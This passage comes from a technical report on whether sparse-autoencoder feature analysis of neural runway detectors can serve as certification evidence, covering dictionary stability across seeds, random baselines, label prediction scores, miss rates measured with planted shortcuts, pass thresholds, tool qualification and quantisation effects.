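Barez and colleagues give formulas for most of these. Necessity is 1 minus the share of the behaviour that remains after the edit. In the invented experiment described earlier, removing the hand unit cut false knife detections from 60 to 15, so its necessity is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. The control edits left 57 false detections, for a necessity of 0.05. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. Removing the unit also made the detector miss 10 real knives in hands and one without a hand, so its specificity is 45/(45 + 10 + 1), or 0.80.

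### Do two dictionaries find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If different starting numbers lead to different atoms, an inspector's list of features depends partly on chance.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained two top-k autoencoders from different starting points on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They then paired the atoms of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. The average cosine distance between paired atoms was 0.433, which is equivalent to a cosine of 0.567 or an angle of about 55 degrees, so many of the pairs are unlikely to have represented the same feature. The figure may not be typical, because these dictionaries reproduced only 57% of the variation in the activations and covered a single class of image.

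Brzozowski and Chung mainly studied a proposed remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, in which every atom must be a weighted average of typical activation vectors. The distance between the two archetypal runs was lower, at 0.243, but both had started from the same atoms. When they dropped the constraint and kept the shared start, the distance fell further, to 0.068. The agreement therefore came from the shared start. In a language model, they could follow two archetypal runs with different starts, and those dictionaries converged at only about half the rate of ordinary ones. An applicant that reports agreement between its dictionaries should also have to show that they started from different atoms.

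Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an early language model. They counted a feature as found again if another autoencoder had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. After ten times as much training, about 8% were still unstable. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the top-k type.

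They also partly defend dictionaries. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. For example, one dictionary might describe a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine between atoms from the two dictionaries is 0.67, so none match, but both dictionaries cover the same region. Engineers could then test the effect of the whole region instead of relying on one atom.

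*PhysSAE* (2026) found something similar in networks that solve physics equations. Atoms from different autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but its measure of how localised causal effects are stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained from new seeds. Other researchers have tried to make the atoms more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung report in *Aligned Training* (2026) that linking each unit's encoder weights to its atom significantly improves agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features that kept reappearing.

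An applicant could reasonably base a claim on features that appear in nearly every dictionary. Rarely active features are more of a problem, because the unstable features in GPT-2 were active at only 0.18% of positions, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. If a dangerous feature appears in only 5% of dictionaries, engineers would need to learn 59 dictionaries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

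### Does a trained dictionary beat a random one?

A dictionary with thousands of units will contain some that match almost any concept by chance, so good scores mean little without a random baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. On a test of predicting concepts in language from five units at a time, these versions did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

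Gerasimov and colleagues applied a stricter control by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. This network had learned nothing, yet the automatic labels for its features could still score highly, so a convincing label is not enough to show that a network has learned the feature. Comparing seeds revealed the problem, because few of these features reappeared reliably from one seed to another.

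In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 against human labels for attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, or objects in COCO photographs. For each concept, they searched for up to three units that together were active in the images labeled with it, and scored the match by F1.

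A unit can match a label because of something that usually accompanies the concept, so the team also made pairs of images that differed in one respect. They used an image generator to change a bird's breast from solid to spotted, for example, or to remove an umbrella from a street. They then checked whether the matched units switched on or off as they should:

score = Δ(added concept) − Δ(removed concept),

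where Δ is the average change in whether any of the concept's units is active. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" units switch on in 60 and off in 5, while the "solid" units switch off in 50 and on in 10. The changes are +0.55 and −0.40, so the score is 0.95 out of a possible 2.

Both measures fell clearly when the team replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, and the score for edited images dropped to nearly zero. Three measures from earlier work didn't reliably distinguish these cases, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a better score than the trained ones.

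The edited images also revealed a problem with large dictionaries. For top-k autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 units, but the score for edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra units seem to have created more chances for a unit to correlate with a concept without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

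A similar test would be practical for a runway detector. Engineers could add haze to clear images and check whether the "haze" units activate and the "runway edge" units don't change. Passing the test would support the units' names, but it wouldn't show that the detector uses those units to place its boxes.

### Do the labels predict anything?

If a unit's label is right, someone who knows it should be able to predict where the unit will be active in new images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated this test for vision:

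1. Find the ten images that activate a unit most strongly, divide each into a 4 by 4 grid, and have one model describe every square in words.
2. Give a language model the descriptions and the unit's activations for five of these images, and ask it what the unit responds to.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the descriptions of ten more images, five from the original ten and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
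4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

They tested 27 combinations of three types of autoencoder, three image models and three datasets. The table averages their results for each type.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of units active | Variation reproduced | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (penalises total activity) | 50% | 96% | 0.26 |
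| Top-k | 20% | 94% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 |

All three types reproduced the activations well, but their labels predicted little. No combination had an average score above 0.43. Top-k autoencoders, which Nandigramwar and colleagues applied to Grounding DINO, scored lowest. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a dictionary that uses a fifth of its units at once is hardly sparse. The written descriptions also lose information, so a low score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless.

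On the other hand, the test is easy in that the labeller only has to distinguish images that activate the unit very strongly from random ones. A "runway edge" unit that also responds weakly to motorways could score well, even though an inspector would most want to know about its response to motorways.

The team compared the language model with 16 people on two units, labeled "branches" and "water". The model scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63 and disagreed considerably with one another. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.62, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. This is weak evidence that a language model can replace human inspectors, particularly since most people could work out each label.

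The measures of interpretability also gave different results. The label score did not correlate strongly with an existing measure of how much the images that activate a unit resemble each other, and neither correlated strongly with how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations. An applicant who could choose the measure after seeing the results could probably find one that made its dictionary look good.

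### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can reproduce 90% of the variation in a detector's activations and still describe less than 90% of what the detector has learned, because the percentage gives most weight to whatever is common and strong. Suppose the squared distance between an activation vector and the mean vector averages 100, and a certain feature adds 100 to that squared distance in one patch out of 1,000. The feature then accounts for 0.1% of the variation, so a dictionary could miss a hundred separate features of this kind and still reproduce 90%.

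Training tends to make such omissions more likely, because using an atom for something rare in the training data does little to reduce the autoencoder's loss. Klotz and colleagues also found direct signs of missing information when linear models using the original activations predicted the human labels much better than the dictionary's units did. The image models therefore represented attributes that the dictionaries hadn't separated out.

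Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter little on average is only partly reassuring, because a rarely active feature can still cause too many failures. For example, a feature that is active on one approach in 5,000 and makes the detector miss the runway every time would have almost no effect on average performance, but it would cause failures at twice the limit of one in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues set for their runway detector.

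Barez and colleagues suggest measuring completeness by performance as well as by variation. Engineers run the network with the rebuilt activations and see how much of its performance survives:

recovery = (rebuilt loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss).

Here the loss is the network's error, and the ablated loss is the error after engineers replace the layer's activations with something uninformative, such as their average. If the loss is 1.0 with the original activations, 1.2 with the rebuilt ones and 5.0 with the ablated ones, the recovery is 3.8/4, or 95%. Recovery is more relevant to safety than the share of variation, but it is still an average, so the survey also recommends studying the inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. For a runway detector, an engineer could sort the images by reconstruction error and inspect the worst few hundred, which might reveal a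 feature that has no atom.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an applicant searches a detector's features for shortcuts and finds none. The detector may have none, or it may have one in the unexplained part of the activations, in a layer that nobody analysed, or in a unit with the wrong label. The value of the result depends on how often the method misses shortcuts.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a detector has a dangerous shortcut. If the search method misses 58% of shortcuts and never reports false ones, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 13%. If the method misses 5%, finding nothing lowers it to about 1%.

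Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting shortcuts in test networks, because they then know what there is to find. *What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 image classifiers with planted triggers, such as small grey squares. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used more varied triggers, including a small patch, the style of the whole picture, and a certain object that appears naturally in the scene. The object triggers are the most similar to the shortcuts in real detectors.

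In that benchmark, which contained 12 triggers, people looked at pictures produced by interpretability tools and tried to identify the trigger from eight options. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) cites a success rate of 49% and reports that one entry later set a new record. Guessing alone would give 12.5%. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time and missed it about 58%, the miss rate used in the example above. An inspector would find the task harder, because they would have no list of eight possible shortcuts that includes the right one. The competition partly addressed this by including four secret triggers that entrants could use any method to find.

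To test the method on runway detectors, engineers could train 60 detectors, each with a different false cue in its training images, such as haze, a camera timestamp or a particular colour of grass. They would confirm that each detector relies on its cue, mix in some normal detectors, and give them all to analysts who don't know the cues. If the analysts find all 60 cues, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If they find 45, the estimated miss rate is 25%. Their reports on the normal detectors show how often the method leads them to suspect a cue that isn't there.

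A planted shortcut may be easier to find than a natural one, because the engineers made it strong enough to confirm that it was there. Natural shortcuts can be weak, and several may combine. The competition's organisers call their benchmark a basic sanity check and note that not all real faults resemble planted triggers. A method has to find planted shortcuts before it is ready to support a safety case, but even then it may miss natural ones.

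### Where to set the pass mark

Even a reliable finding about features needs a standard to meet. Engineers can set one for a miss rate in the hazard analysis by calculating how many missed runways the rest of the system can tolerate. They have no comparable way to convert a necessity score of 0.75 or a label score of 0.35 into a probability of failure. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their framework may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration.

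The detectors with planted shortcuts could provide this. Suppose a score measures how far a detector's boxes move when engineers remove everything that its dictionary labels as background. Engineers could calculate the score for the 60 faulty detectors and for 60 normal ones, then choose a threshold that separates the groups. If 57 of the faulty detectors and three of the normal ones exceeded it, the measured error rate would be 5% for each group. An authority could decide whether these error rates were acceptable, at least for faults like the planted ones.

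The threshold would apply only to the kind of detector, layer and dictionary used in the calibration. The applicant would also have to set the threshold before analysing the detector it wants to certify.

### Qualifying the tools and the people

Under DO-178C, engineers must qualify a software tool if it automates or replaces part of the required work and nobody checks its output. A companion document, DO-330, describes how. A program that searches for shortcuts would probably need to be qualified if an applicant used the fact that it found none to justify fewer tests, because an error in the program could leave a fault undetected.

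Qualification usually shows that a tool does what its requirements state. Engineers could show that a K-SVD program finds the dictionary with the smallest error it can reach, but that dictionary could still misdescribe the detector. Qualification would therefore also need evidence that the method works, such as how often it misses shortcuts planted in a detector.

Automatic labelling makes this harder because the language model is part of the tool. When Chiaburu and colleagues changed only the language model, the average label score for the same autoencoder ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. An applicant would have to use one exact version of the language model and repeat the validation after any update.

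The assessor's independence also matters more for internal evidence than for an ordinary test score, because whoever analyses the features has to choose the layer, dictionary size, random seed and examples to show. If 20 reasonable analyses each have an independent 5% chance of giving a flattering result by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%. DO-178C already requires someone other than the developer to carry out some checks on the most critical software. For internal evidence, the assessor could choose the seeds, learn a separate dictionary and withhold from the applicant the images used to test the labels. Reviewing the applicant's pictures would be a much weaker check, because the assessor would see only what the applicant had selected.

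### When the network changes

The detector that engineers analyse on a workstation may differ from the one that runs on the aircraft, because they often quantise the network by rounding its weights and activations. If the smallest step is 0.01, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.23. Each change is tiny, but the network's output combines millions of them.

A small change can also switch units on or off. Suppose a top-k autoencoder can keep one more unit active, and the grass unit scores 1.20 and the hedge unit 1.18. If quantisation changes the scores to 1.17 and 1.19, the hedge unit becomes active and the grass unit drops to zero. The detector's boxes might not move, but a monitor that checks which units are active could reach a different decision.

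Engineers can measure this by running both versions on the same images, encoding the activations with the same dictionary and comparing the active units. They should also repeat the most important interventions on the quantised version. Durand and colleagues already calculate the final performance figures on the version for the aircraft's computer, and claims about features should be tested on that version too.

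After compilation, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, engineers may be unable to record the activations of a layer they analysed earlier. Compilers often merge several steps into one, so some intermediate activations never reach memory. The engineers could instruct the compiler to output the layer, but this changes the program and may slow it down. Otherwise, they have to argue from the close agreement between the outputs of the original and compiled networks, and this argument is weakest for rare images that the comparison didn't include.

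Retraining causes the largest change. The old dictionary may no longer fit, and a claim that "unit 212 represents haze" becomes meaningless if the new dictionary has a different unit 212. It is easier to carry over a claim about effects, such as "adding haze to a clear image, or removing the haze-related part of the activations, moves the box by less than two pixels." Engineers would still have to repeat the test, but they could use the same procedure and pass mark for every version.

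### Persuasion and proof

A sceptic could argue that these weaknesses make internal evidence worse than useless. A memorable picture of a unit responding neatly to threshold markings may reassure an assessor far more than it should. Gerasimov and colleagues' work on a random GPT-2 shows that plausible labels can come from a network that has learned nothing. If such evidence leads an authority to accept fewer test flights, it makes the system less safe.

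Supporters can reply that internal evidence only has to add something to testing, not prove by itself that a detector is safe. The amount it adds can be calculated. Suppose a detector's test score is equally likely whether it relies on runway edges or on haze, so the assessor gives each a 50% probability. The applicant then reports that the detector has a clear runway-edge feature. If 90% of detectors that rely on edges have such a feature, and 60% of those that rely on haze do too, the probability that this one relies on edges rises only to 60%. If the applicant instead reports a favourable result from an intervention, and such results occur in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

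The reply is sound, but it depends on the figures for bad detectors, which most studies of features don't measure. Without those figures, an assessor can't tell whether a result adds a great deal or almost nothing.

Weaknesses in an analysis matter less when it finds a fault. If a dictionary suggests that a detector relies on haze, engineers can test the detector on clear images. The test will show whether the suspicion is right even if the dictionary was unstable, incomplete or mislabelled, and a false lead wastes only some time. When an analysis finds nothing wrong, no single test can confirm the result, so any weakness in the method could mean that a fault was missed. An authority could therefore accept internal evidence quite freely as a reason to demand more tests, but much more cautiously as a reason to require fewer.

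Even when engineers examine a detector's internals only to get ideas for tests, they should check whether the same effort would be better spent on other methods. Barez and colleagues list purely behavioural methods among the baselines that interpretability studies too often leave out. In a fair comparison, two teams would get the same budget and the same detectors with planted shortcuts, only one team would see the activations, and evaluators would count the shortcuts each team found.
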